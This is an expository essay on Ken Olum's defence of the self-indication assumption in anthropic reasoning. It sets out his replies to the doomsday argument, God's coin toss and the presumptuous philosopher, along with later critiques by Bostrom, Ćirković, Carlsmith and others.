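# Ken Olum's replies to objections against the self-indication assumption

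## The doomsday argument and Olum's case for counting possible observers

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the principle that, given that you exist, you should raise the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If one theory implies a thousand times as many observers as its rival, its probability relative to that rival rises a thousandfold. An observer is a being who can reason about its own place in the world, though what else should count as one is disputed. Philosophers and cosmologists became interested in the principle mainly because it cancels the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history makes early extinction more probable than we would otherwise think.

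Ken Olum is a research professor at Tufts University's Institute of Cosmology and works mostly on gravitational waves and cosmic strings. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he defended SIA as the right answer to the doomsday argument and tried to meet the objections of the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper in 2002. Its central proposal is that we should treat possible observers (those who exist if some hypothesis is true, whether or not it is) the same as actual observers. Olum knew that SIA has strange results of its own but accepted them because he thought the case for the principle was good.

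### The doomsday argument in numbers

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed it in print from 1989. It starts from your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Olum compares a future in which humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion people in all, with one in which it lasts long enough to reach 200 trillion. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, uses the same totals and gives the short future a 5% probability, as a fairly optimistic person might after considering risks such as meteor impacts and nuclear war. That 5% is a prior probability, the probability you give a hypothesis before you count the evidence in question.

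The evidence is your birth rank, and to use it you need to know how probable that rank was on each hypothesis. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) supplies the answer. Under SSA you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you treat yourself as a random member. Let the class be all humans, past and future. Then your chance of having any particular rank is one divided by the total number of humans, provided the total is at least that large:

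$$P(\text{rank} \mid \text{short}) = \frac{1}{200\ \text{billion}}, \qquad P(\text{rank} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{1}{200\ \text{trillion}}$$

Your rank is a thousand times more probable if the future is short. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{rank}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/1000} \approx 0.98.$$

The probability has therefore risen from 5% to 98%, although you have learned nothing new about meteors or weapons. The odds change by the same factor wherever you start, so someone who started at one in a thousand would finish at about even odds.

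The doomsday argument's reasoning looks less like a trick when compared with an ordinary case. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković describes two urns, one with ten numbered balls and one with a million. If you draw ball number 7 from the left urn, you should be almost certain that the left urn is the one with ten balls. The doomsday argument applies the same calculation to people.

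You could avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion by rejecting SSA, but Olum accepts SSA, and it is hard to do without in some cases. Bostrom imagines a hundred prisoners in a dungeon whose cells are painted on the outside, ninety blue and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should surely assign a 90% probability to its being blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. This holds even if the prisoners were not assigned to their cells by lot. Bostrom and Ćirković stress in their reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, that SSA is a rule for setting certain conditional probabilities and does not imply a physical lottery for places in history.

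### How SIA cancels the shift

Olum's complaint is that the calculation leaves something out. A species that runs to 200 trillion people offers far more chances to exist at all than one that stops at 200 billion, and on his view you should take that into account before you look at your birth rank. Write $N(h)$ for the number of observers that exist if hypothesis $h$ is true. SIA then says

$$P(h \mid \text{I exist}) \propto N(h)\,P(h).$$

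With the same 5% prior, the short future gets a weight of 0.05 × 200 billion, or 10 billion, and the long future gets 0.95 × 200 trillion, or 190 trillion. The odds against early extinction are therefore 19,000 to 1. Birth rank then favours the short future by a factor of a thousand, as before, which reduces the odds to 19 to 1 and returns the probability of the short future to 5%.

This does not depend on the numbers. For any hypothesis on which at least 60 billion people live, SIA multiplies by $N(h)$ and the birth rank divides by it:

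$$P(h \mid \text{rank}) \propto \frac{1}{N(h)} \times N(h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

The remaining risk is whatever you would estimate from the dangers themselves. Olum cautioned that those dangers are serious and that nobody should relax because of his paper.

The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks made this argument before Olum, in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) that the assumption exactly cancels the doomsday argument, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the reply independently in 1999. Bostrom later named it the self-indication assumption (SIA). According to Ćirković, Dieks had strong reservations about SIA. In *Reasoning about the future* (2007), Dieks instead bases his case on the point that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk already reflect our knowledge of when we live.

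Kopf and colleagues explain the cancellation with two roads, one with few houses and one with many. If you pick a house at random from both roads, it is probably on the road with more houses. If you then learn that it is, say, the fifth from the north end, you should go back to even odds, because each road has exactly one fifth house.

Kopf and colleagues do not claim to have proved the doomsday argument wrong. They acknowledge that a defender can start from the probability of a long human history *given that you are somewhere in it*, and that the shift toward early extinction is correct from that starting point. They prefer to start from the probability of the history itself, whether or not you are in it, because that seems more basic. Everyone in the dispute accepts the arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether your existence should move you from the probability of the history itself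 to its probability given that you are in it.

### God's coin toss

Olum takes the central problem from a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had used. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else, and everybody knows the set-up. You find that your room number is 10 or lower. How probable is it that the coin fell heads?

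Leslie and Bostrom begin with the fair coin, which gives heads a probability of 1/2 before you see your room number. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, you had only a 1 in 100 chance of being in one of them. Once you see that your number is ten or lower, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%. The doomsday argument works the same way, with heads standing for the short future.

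Olum starts by counting the people you might be, ten if the coin fell heads and a thousand if it fell tails. Since the coin is fair, the probability of heads before you see your room number is 10/1,010, or about 1%. A low number is a hundred times as likely under heads as under tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to exactly 1/2. The two outcomes are then equally likely because there are ten ways for the coin to land heads with you in a low-numbered room and ten ways for it to land tails with you in one.

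If God skips the coin toss and creates both groups, there are 1,010 actual people, and all parties agree on how to reason. You should first think that you are almost certainly in the large group. If you then find yourself in a low-numbered room, you should regard the two groups as equally likely. Bostrom makes the same calculation for civilisations in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Suppose you know that the universe contains a million species with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Most observers belong to the large species, so learning that you are human makes it likely that humanity is one of them. Learning that you were born early in your species' history cancels this shift and leaves your ordinary estimate of extinction risk unchanged. SIA applies the same reasoning when only one of the groups will ever exist.

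Olum finds it hard to see why that difference should matter so much. If God tosses the coin many times, there will almost certainly be many small and many large groups, and the doomsday effect nearly vanishes even by Leslie's reasoning. Leslie accepted this, and concluded that in the single case you should ignore which bets would win over many repetitions. Olum thinks a method of assigning probabilities is wrong if its odds differ vastly from those a bettor should take.

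The difference is odder still if the coin toss is a quantum event. If every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, as the many-worlds interpretation holds, both groups exist and there is no doomsday effect, whereas there is one if only a single outcome happens. The chance of a disaster would then depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. This does not trouble Bostrom and Ćirković, who see no reason why the two versions of the theory must be impossible to tell apart by observation and would welcome a way to do it. Their answer is reasonable for cosmology but less satisfying for the odds of an asteroid strike.

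### Random and guaranteed selection

Olum replaces God with an experimenter to show what each side assumes. You are one of a very large pool of volunteers, waiting alone in a room. The experimenter describes the experiment to you and then runs it in one of two ways.

Under random selection, the experimenter tosses a fair coin, draws ten people from the pool on heads or a thousand on tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If the pool has a million people, your chance of selection is 10 in a million on heads and 1,000 in a million on tails, so finding yourself in a room raises the probability of tails to about 99%. If you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, the probability returns to 1/2, and SIA gives the same figures at both steps.

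Under guaranteed selection, the experimenter includes you however the coin lands. She adds nine other people if it lands heads and 999 if it lands tails. She then assigns the rooms at random. You already knew you would take part, so you learn nothing when the experiment starts, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Learning that your room number is low then raises it to about 99%, as Leslie and Bostrom say.

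Olum expects no disagreement about either experiment. He asks which one is like God's coin toss and our own position in the world, and answers that it is random selection.

Leslie had already objected to this picture, in a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote. In an ordinary lottery the players exist whether or not they get a ticket, which is why holding one can be evidence that many were sold. We were never in that position, and it seems wrong to Leslie to think of ourselves as former "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances improved with the number of bodies. The objection has some force, because God's coin toss involves no pool of people waiting outside the rooms. But God gave no guarantee to anybody either, and Olum's first argument depends on that.

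### Three arguments for SIA

Under random selection, everyone in a room can reason in the same way. This isn't true under guaranteed selection, because at most ten people can be guaranteed a place, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand people are there only because of that result, and they must have started with different information from yours if you were guaranteed a place. Nothing in the description of God's coin toss singles anyone out for such a guarantee.

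The fact that you exist, and so must be one of those God created, does not show that the guaranteed model is right. A volunteer picked at random can also say "I was picked", and the experiment is still a random one. The guaranteed model gives Leslie's and Bostrom's figures only if God had to create *you* in particular however the coin fell, and on tails also created many others whom he did not have to create. Few people would want to say this. The argument seriously weakens the guaranteed model but gives less support to the random one, because a follower of Leslie can say that creation resembles neither experiment and that SSA was never meant to describe a selection.

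Olum's second argument needs no model of selection. Let tails always produce ten billion people, and let heads produce some number $N$ that you know. You have not yet seen your room number. Under SIA the probability of heads is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{N}{N + 10^{10}},$$

which is 1/2 when the groups are equal, about one in a billion when $N$ is ten, and about one in ten billion when $N$ is one. At $N = 0$ it is zero, as it has to be, since on heads you would not be there to wonder. Under SSA alone it is 1/2 for ten billion people, 1/2 for ten and 1/2 for a single person, and then it falls at a stroke to zero when that last person goes.

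The jump is awkward for SSA but not a contradiction, and a defender can say that it is in the right place. Your existence rules out only an empty world, since one observer is enough for a world to be observed. This defence takes the evidence to be that *someone* exists, whereas Olum takes it to be that *you* exist. If a world has only one inhabitant, that inhabitant is very unlikely to be you. Olum's reading makes the curve smooth, but it also brings back the idea Leslie found suspect, that there was a "you" who might never have existed.

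In the third argument, a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity makes a binding plan to colonise space only if the star explodes. In total, 200 billion people will ever live if it doesn't explode, and 200 trillion if it does. An explosion would therefore put you among the earliest tiny fraction of humanity, so SSA alone cuts its probability from 90% to under 1%. We seem to have made the explosion unlikely just by deciding what we would do after it. The plan would even seem to affect the past, because the star may have already exploded, with its light still on the way. SIA favours the larger population by the same factor that SSA disfavours it, so under SIA the probability stays at 90%.

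Olum adapted the case from Bostrom, who had a future world government use the same plan to ward off bursts of gamma rays. Bostrom denied that the case shows any real power over the bursts. Adopting the plan would be a *sign* that they will not come, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it. And if we never adopt the plan, it is false that the bursts would not have come had we adopted it. Olum found this argument strange, and thought it easier to conclude that reasoning that leads to such conclusions is incorrect. Bostrom's distinction removes the apparent power over the bursts, but not the belief that they will not come if the plan is adopted. Bostrom also grants that decision theories that consider evidence but ignore causes would recommend the plan if the bursts were bad enough.

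Olum's two ways of selecting subjects also explain where the apparent power comes from. An experimenter puts ten people in the first ten rooms, and the tenth tosses a coin and calls it. If the call is wrong, she fills the remaining 990 rooms. If she picks everyone at random, your being in a low-numbered room tells you nothing about whether the call is right. For your room number to be informative, she would have to place you among the first ten if the call is going to be right and anywhere in the thousand if it is going to be wrong, so she would have to know the result before the toss. Your room number would then give you some of her foreknowledge. Nobody supposes that we got our birth ranks this way.

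Ćirković defends SSA on two further grounds. First, he argues that backward causation is absurd only if someone could use it to create a contradiction, such as by preventing the very act that caused the earlier event. Second, he responds to Olum's intuition that the chance of an asteroid strike should not depend on its consequences. He argues that this probability reflects our ignorance, since we do not fully understand what causes such impacts.

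*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a later paper in *Synthese*, gives a case that avoids the second of these points. A device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, produces 47. The world faces few other threats and would otherwise have a very large future population. The chance of a 47 is known to be 2%. If survival means a thousand times as many people, SSA alone raises this to about 95%, while under SIA it remains 2%. The paper argues that nobody should expect a 47, whether or not anyone's choices caused it.

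## Two conclusions Olum accepts, about Leslie's galaxy theory and the presumptuous philosopher

Olum accepted two consequences of SIA that its critics consider absurd. In one, a scientific theory ends up no more probable than its rival despite making a successful prediction. In the other, a philosopher settles a question of cosmology without an experiment. In both cases, Olum qualified his acceptance and supported it by comparing rival theories with a mixed population that actually exists.

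### A galaxy theory whose prediction comes true

Leslie's example is a theory that the astrophysicist L. S. Marochnik published in 1983. It implies that planets, and therefore observers, occur only around stars near the corotation distance, where stars orbit the galaxy's centre at the same rate as the spiral pattern rotates. The Sun is close to this distance. To make Leslie's case stronger, Olum supposes that Marochnik proposed the theory before anyone knew where in the galaxy the Sun was. Finding the Sun near the corotation distance would then look like a striking success for the theory.

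Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the galaxy's stars are in this zone, and that on physical grounds Marochnik's theory is exactly as probable as a rival on which planets form everywhere. The rival implies a hundred times as many observers. Marochnik's theory then has these probabilities:

| Stage | With SIA | With SSA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Physical grounds only | 50% | 50% |
| After counting observers | about 1% | 50% |
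| After finding the Sun in the zone | 50% | about 99% |

Leslie thought the discovery should obviously count as important support for Marochnik's theory. It seems not to under SIA, because both theories imply the same number of observers in our position. Leslie concluded that SIA is wrong.

Olum answers that the evidence does support the theory, because whichever principle you use, you have much better reason to believe it after the observation than before. The odds on Marochnik's theory rise a hundredfold in both columns, since the Sun had to be in the zone if the theory is true and had only a 1% chance of being there if it is false. Leslie can still object to the starting point. Under SIA, the theory has to make a successful prediction just to recover the probability it had on physical grounds.

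Olum assigns the theory such a low initial probability because it implies few observers. Ćirković objects that this reasoning begs the question because it only restates SIA. That would be true if Olum were arguing for SIA, but he is answering Leslie's charge that followers of SIA could not give the prediction any credit. Olum is entitled to assume SIA when he explains what its followers would think.

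Olum also remarks that you might have doubted the theory because astronomers could have refuted it at once by finding the Sun somewhere else. Ćirković replies that by that standard people in the sixteenth century should have doubted Copernicus, and that on Karl Popper's view of science, being easy to refute is a merit in a theory. Ćirković is right to reject the remark. Under SSA with even odds, the observation has a 49.5% chance of refuting the theory and a 50.5% chance of raising its probability to 99%. These average out at 50%, so the risk of refutation is no reason to start with a lower probability.

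Olum supports returning to 50% mainly with a case in which both kinds of galaxy are real. Suppose a universe has equal numbers of galaxies with planets around every star and galaxies with planets only in the special zone. You should first think that you almost certainly live in a galaxy full of planets. If you then find that your star is in the zone, you should consider both types equally likely, because each contains half of the planets in such zones. Favouring the planet-poor galaxies because they "explain" your position would be a mistake.

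He then replaces the galaxies with two theories about dark matter, the unseen matter in the universe. Suppose that cosmologists think hot and cold dark matter equally likely, and then discover that every star would have planets if dark matter is cold, but only stars in the zone would if it is hot. Olum made up this link between dark matter and planets for the example. He thinks the cosmologists should then strongly favour cold dark matter, and should return to even odds when they find that the Sun is in the zone. A follower of Leslie can accept the argument about galaxies and still reject this one, because here only one of the two populations will ever exist. Olum admits that it is "quite counterintuitive" not to believe a theory that has made a correct prediction.

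### The presumptuous philosopher

A follower of SIA gives odds of a hundred to one against Marochnik's theory before anyone locates the Sun. In the presumptuous philosopher case, the best-known objection to SIA, the odds are far longer and there is no observation to even them up.

Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, imagines that by 2100 physicists have only two candidates left for a theory of everything. Both imply a finite universe. On T1 it contains a trillion trillion observers ($10^{24}$), and on T2 a trillion trillion trillion ($10^{36}$). Considerations of symmetry favour neither. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since T2 is already about a trillion times more likely. With equal priors, SIA does give

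$$P(T_1 \mid \text{I exist}) = \frac{10^{24}}{10^{24} + 10^{36}} \approx 10^{-12}.$$

Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway, using equipment that gives the wrong answer once in a billion runs, and the result favours T1. The philosopher would still think T2 a thousand times more likely and would conclude that the equipment had given the wrong answer.

In the doomsday argument, knowing your birth rank cancels the effect of SIA. Bostrom explains that this can't happen here because you don't know your rank among all the observers in the cosmos. Your rank within your own species may be evidence about how many species die out early, but not about how many species there are. That leaves what he calls a "raw bias towards populous worlds". Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tried to remove this contrast by arguing that the doomsday argument also works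 for someone with no idea of their rank. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defended Bostrom by arguing that Monton's attempt fails.

Olum says that the philosopher is right, provided that the two theories seemed about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. But even if the physicists had favoured T1 by a million to one, SIA would still make T2 a million times more likely than T1. Only a prior of about one in a trillion for T2 would make the theories equally likely, and Olum suggests that very large universes may deserve priors that low.

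The philosopher's position would be harder to defend if observation had already refuted it. Ćirković applies the same two numbers to the observers within our horizon, the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us. The larger number then comes to about $10^{25}$ observers per galaxy, which seems wildly implausible. Olum wondered why, if SIA is right, we don't live in a galaxy full of intelligent species. He suggested that something else, such as how much the early universe expanded, may affect the total number of observers more than the number of species per galaxy does. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats the lack of any sign of other civilisations as an SIA version of the Fermi paradox. It argues that defenders of SIA need some process that keeps the number of observers down, such as a destructive artificial "infection".

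In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that SIA makes the failed prediction. Under SIA, only observers with the same evidence as you count, and your evidence includes a sky that looks empty. You therefore couldn't be anyone in a crowded galaxy whose inhabitants can all see their neighbours. This answers the objection based on the empty sky but not the one based on T1 and T2, since the extra observers on T2 may be too far away for anyone to notice.

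### Not knowing where you are and not knowing which theory is true

Olum again argues from a case where both kinds of universe exist. Suppose everyone accepts a single theory on which there are many universes, some a trillion times larger than others. If there are as many large ones as small ones, nearly all observers live in large ones, and you should be practically certain that you do too. Nobody would call this presumptuous. Olum thinks you should reason the same way when T1 and T2 are rival theories.

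The cases differ because under a single theory all the observers exist and you only have to work out which one you are, whereas with rival theories, the observers that one of them describes may never have existed. Bostrom holds that you are a sample only from observers who actually exist, since nobody else can think of themselves as a sample. He describes a case in which SIA would be right. A messenger picks someone at random from all possible observers, checks whether that person exists anywhere, and reports back to an angel. The angel could have learned that the person does not exist, which you could never have learned about yourself.

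But Bostrom lets your existence count against theories on which there would probably be no observers, even though nobody could observe that outcome either. So he can't rule out your existence as evidence just because you could never learn that you don't exist. He also has to claim that the evidence is only that *someone* exists, which is what the two sides disagreed about in God's coin toss.

Jesse Clifton makes a similar objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. An urn holds either ten balls or a hundred, with equal probability, and you draw one. You would say that the odds are even, rather than count 110 balls you might have drawn and put the odds at ten to one in favour of the hundred. The example shows that counting possibilities is not always right. However, you draw exactly one ball in either case, so the example assumes that your existence is like a draw that was bound to happen,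 and Olum denies this.

Olum also identifies a problem with treating the two sorts of ignorance differently. Suppose God makes ten humans if a coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are human. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2 if chimpanzees are outside your reference class and about 99% if they are in it. To find the probability, you would need to know about the minds of chimpanzees, even though you know you aren't one. You wouldn't need to know this if God made both groups instead of using a coin to choose between them.

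Bostrom gives an example that evokes a strong intuition against SIA. He imagines a fortune wheel with a one in a thousand chance of producing a million observers, and otherwise producing one. Under SIA you should be about 99.9% sure that the improbable result came up, yet nothing you see would be surprising if you were the only observer. The comparison with a mixed population makes SIA look natural, but someone with Bostrom's intuition can reject it without contradiction.

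### Later defences of the philosopher

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's conclusion is bad, but thinks it may be a "good bullet", an unwelcome result worth accepting because the alternatives are worse. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers insisted on rejecting that claim whatever the consequences, and ended up with theories he finds much stranger. He argues only that we shouldn't give up everything else to avoid the philosopher's conclusion, not that we should accept it.

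Olum also argues that the philosopher's confidence follows from a common answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, she must judge how probable it is that the coin landed heads. If they instead woke her on both days however the coin fell, the four combinations of coin and day should each have a probability of 1/4. If she then learned that she was not in the combination of heads and Tuesday, three equally probable combinations would remain, and heads would have a probability of 1/3. The original problem seems to leave her in the same position. If tails led to a trillion wakings, the same reasoning would give heads a probability of about one in a trillion, and Beauty would be as confident as the philosopher.

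Bostrom accepts a similar link but argues in the opposite direction. He sees no relevant difference between the philosopher's case and a coin toss that decides how many people exist, so if we reject the philosopher's reasoning, we should also reject SIA for the coin toss. The small cases seem a better place to start, because few people have reliable intuitions about trillions of observers. But philosophers disagree about the small cases too, and some say that Sleeping Beauty should answer 1/2.

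Carlsmith tries to make SIA more intuitive as a form of impartiality about who you are. You consider everyone you might be and weight each by the probability that they exist. In Beauty's case this gives heads a probability of 1/3. But tails then seems twice as likely as heads, and if you update the weights to match, heads falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and tails approaches certainty. You can prevent this by using only the probabilities from before you considered your own existence, though Carlsmith prefers not to rely on the idea.

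A case with two coins works better. If the first lands heads, God makes either Alice or Bob, depending on the second coin. If the first lands tails, he makes both. You learn that you are Bob. Bob exists in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the first coin lands heads in one of those three, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Alice would get the same answer, so it seems you should accept it even before you know which of them you are. This argument doesn't require counting copies of Bob. Under SSA the answer is 1/2, because on tails you might have been Alice.

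A critic can reply that theories of physics come with no list of people like Alice and Bob who may or may not exist. The statistician Radford Neal's method, called full non-indexical conditioning, needs no such list. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that you take as your evidence that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. If each of $N$ observers has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of matching, the probability of this is about $N\varepsilon$, so the evidence again favours theories with larger populations. Brewer and colleagues consider this a fault because, with the priors in their example, a woman who had spent her whole life in a cell could be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

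Matthew Adelstein goes further than Carlsmith in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, and denies that the philosopher's reasoning is even very counterintuitive. He argues that finding a blueberry is some reason to think there are many blueberries. An obvious objection is that a blueberry in your garden is evidence of how densely blueberries grow, not of how large the universe is. Adelstein replies that this is because you only looked in the garden. If you thought of one particular possible blueberry and could find out whether it existed anywhere, learning that it did would be evidence that there are many. Your existence is like this, since you would know about it wherever you were. The example is very close to Bostrom's messenger. Bostrom would accept the inference about the blueberry but deny that you learn of your own existence in this way.

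Adelstein's other argument is harder to set aside. There are a googolplex of eggs (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is $10^{100}$), and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. You have hatched. If everyone had spent a few seconds in the egg thinking about their chances, you should clearly conclude that all the eggs hatched. But those few seconds hardly seem to matter, so you should conclude the same without them. Adelstein sees no important difference between this case and the presumptuous philosopher's.

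A defender of SSA can accept the conclusion about the thinking eggs, because a googolplex of observers exist on either hypothesis, and almost none of them hatch if only a few million do. If the eggs don't think, the unhatched ones were never observers, so the defender can reject the conclusion. Drawing the line there is consistent but awkward, because whether you should be nearly certain that all the eggs hatched would depend on whether their contents were briefly awake.

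Carlsmith and Adelstein add that nobody should be completely certain of SIA. If you give SIA a probability of 50%, and think T1 and T2 are equally likely if SIA is false, T1 still has a probability of about 25%, and the experiment is well worth doing. So someone can sensibly lean towards SIA, but SIA itself is no less extreme, and they would have to give it up almost entirely if the experiment favoured T1.

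### Presumptuous verdicts under SSA

SSA can make a philosopher just as confident. Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, imagines that humanity knows it is alone in the universe and has ended all risk of early extinction. Physicists again have two theories left. Both imply that the world will end, but T1 implies that it will have contained $10^{24}$ observers in total, and T2 implies $10^{36}$. A philosopher who follows SSA tells the physicists to cancel the experiment, because we are so early that T1 must be a trillion times more likely. Neither philosopher would disagree with the physicists in the other's scenario. Haggstrom concludes that both principles are appallingly presumptuous and that we will probably have to accept something unwelcome whatever we choose.

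In an example from Adelstein, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us once lived. A philosopher who follows SSA objects that we would then be surprisingly late in human history, so the data must be wrong. If there were one quadrillion of these people, rather than the 60 billion births usually assumed, SSA would raise the odds against so large a population by a factor of about 17,000. Good excavations might outweigh that, but no evidence could if the prehistoric population were large enough.

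Bostrom and Ćirković do not think that rejecting SIA commits anyone to such results, because a more developed theory can also reject the doomsday argument, for example by leaving some of the other observers out of your reference class. Adelstein argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Adam doesn't yet know who he is. He knows that the first human will have enough descendants to bring the total to ten billion people unless 20 fair coins all land heads. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human. Without SIA, this news favours a world with one person by ten billion to one, while the odds against 20 heads are only about a million to one. He should therefore be almost sure of 20 heads.

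SIA also produces confidence about improbable events, but only past ones. Adelstein imagines a poker game a century ago that made a finite universe infinite only if the players were dealt many royal flushes. Under SIA, you should believe that they were. He compares this with believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, because present evidence supports both claims about the past. The comparison is generous to SIA, since we have records of Caesar's crossing but the only evidence for the royal flushes is your existence. Still, nobody can use SIA to become confident about a future coin toss by promising to create people afterwards, as the supernova plan seems to allow under SSA.

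Brewer and colleagues offer a way to avoid the original philosopher, and it shows how closely the two kinds of presumption are connected. They add to Neal's evidence the fact that you are the observer "selected" from all $M$ who exist. The probability of the combined evidence is

$$(\varepsilon M) \times \frac{1}{M} = \varepsilon$$

for any world with at least one observer. T1 and T2 are then equally likely again, and the physicists should run their experiment. But the same factor of $1/M$ makes Marochnik's theory 99% probable once astronomers find the Sun in the zone, as Leslie wanted. It also brings back the doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept. They call the effect mild, but for the two futures that Olum compared it is a factor of a thousand.

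## Whether larger universes should start with a lower probability

Olum sided with the presumptuous philosopher only if T1 and T2 started out about equally likely. If a theory should get a lower prior the larger the universe it proposes, T1 and T2 are not equally likely at the start, and the philosopher has no reason to interrupt the physicists.

### The crank and the stranger

Olum came to this idea through a case that looks even worse for SIA. A crank believes that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is garbage. The crank answers that there must be some small chance that they are all wrong, and that SIA will more than make up for it. Suppose you give his theory a prior of one in $10^{1000}$. SIA then makes the odds in its favour

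$$10^{-1000} \times 10^{10^{100}} = 10^{10^{100} - 1000} \text{ to } 1,$$

and taking a thousand away from a googol makes practically no difference. A follower of SIA can resist the crank only by starting with a prior below one in $10^{10^{100}}$. Olum admitted that it seems hard to be so confident that a theory is wrong. Ćirković adds that nobody is anything like as confident that there are no ghosts, or that the Sun does not go round the Earth.

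Olum replied that we already have this sort of confidence in everyday life. A stranger offers to give you $10 tomorrow if you give him a dollar today. You would presumably refuse, which suggests that you think the chance of being paid is below 10%. It would be strange to put it below one in a million, since people who make such offers are sometimes honest. But if he promises $10 million instead, you still keep your dollar, so now you must think the chance is below one in ten million. In general, if you want to maximise your expected winnings and you refuse a promise of $x$ dollars, your probability $p(x)$ that he will pay must satisfy

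$$p(x) < \frac{1}{x}.$$

If no promised payoff is large enough to persuade you to hand over the dollar, then in the long run your trust in the promise must fall at least as fast as the payoff rises. Two refusals alone don't show this, because each only sets an upper limit on your trust.

Ćirković would pay the dollar unless the stranger was wearing a mask or obviously lying about something else. He thinks a slot machine is a better comparison, since a machine has no motive to cheat, and says you should be more willing to put a dollar into a machine that offers a million than into one that offers ten. He reports that Olum conceded in private correspondence that the stranger example carries a lot of social and economic context and may not be the right analogy. But the slot machine has a similar problem, because an owner who wants to make a profit has to make the large jackpots rare.

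The analogy is flawed because a swindler chooses what to promise. He can promise any amount without having the money, while few honest strangers have $10 million to give away, so the size of the promise is evidence about the person making it. This reason for distrust applies to the crank, who could have named any number he liked, but not to T2, because physicists reached it through considerations of symmetry rather than by choosing a size to win an argument.

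We also have a reason to distrust the crank whatever his motives. The probabilities of all the rival claims he might have made, for one copy, two copies, three copies and so on, can't add up to more than 1. Since the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the claim that there are $n$ copies must have a prior below $1/n$ for most large values of $n$. But this argument doesn't apply to T1 and T2. If only two theories are left, each can have a probability of 1/2 whatever they imply about size.

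Neal's method in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) is another way to deal with the crank. Exact copies of the Earth don't make it more likely that someone with your memories exists, because they contain such a person only if the Earth does. Planets that merely resemble the Earth do make it more likely, but only until it is nearly certain that one of them has produced your memories. The crank's theory could still gain a factor of very roughly $10^{30\ \text{billion}}$ in this way, so Neal's method only limits the problem.

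### A penalty for size

Olum applied the lesson of the stranger to cosmology in a single sentence, and said only that it is "possible" that we should think a theory unlikely in proportion to the size of its universe. Bostrom and Ćirković call this size penalty the OLUM-prior. Let $q(h)$ be the probability that a theory deserves on its other merits, and $V(h)$ the size of the universe it proposes. With the penalty, the prior is proportional to $q(h)/V(h)$, and SIA then gives

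$$P(h \mid \text{I exist}) \propto N(h) \times \frac{q(h)}{V(h)}.$$

T2's universe is a trillion times larger than T1's and contains a trillion times as many observers. Its size therefore lowers T2's probability relative to T1's by a factor of a trillion, and its population raises it by the same factor. If the theories are otherwise equally good, each ends up with a probability of 1/2, and the physicists should run their experiment. The crank's planes also increase the universe's size and population by the same factor, so the probability of his theory depends only on its other merits.

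Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy with the stranger "tenuous", and complain that Olum doesn't say what else could justify the penalty. They consider whether Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories, could justify it. But scientists use that principle to avoid unnecessary assumptions and mechanisms, and don't generally object to large amounts of matter. For example, people don't usually reject the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics because it implies too many electrons. Cosmologists show no preference for small universes either, and Bostrom and Ćirković think most of them probably believe the cosmos is infinite.

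Cosmologists show no preference for small universes, but neither would someone who accepted both SIA and the size penalty, because the two adjustments cancel when theories differ only in size. Their practice is therefore evidence only against adopting one without the other. The objection from Occam's razor is harder to answer, because without some independent reason for the penalty, its only purpose seems to be to rescue SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković complain that we were first asked to accept SIA to avoid the doomsday argument, and now have to accept the penalty to avoid the consequences of SIA.

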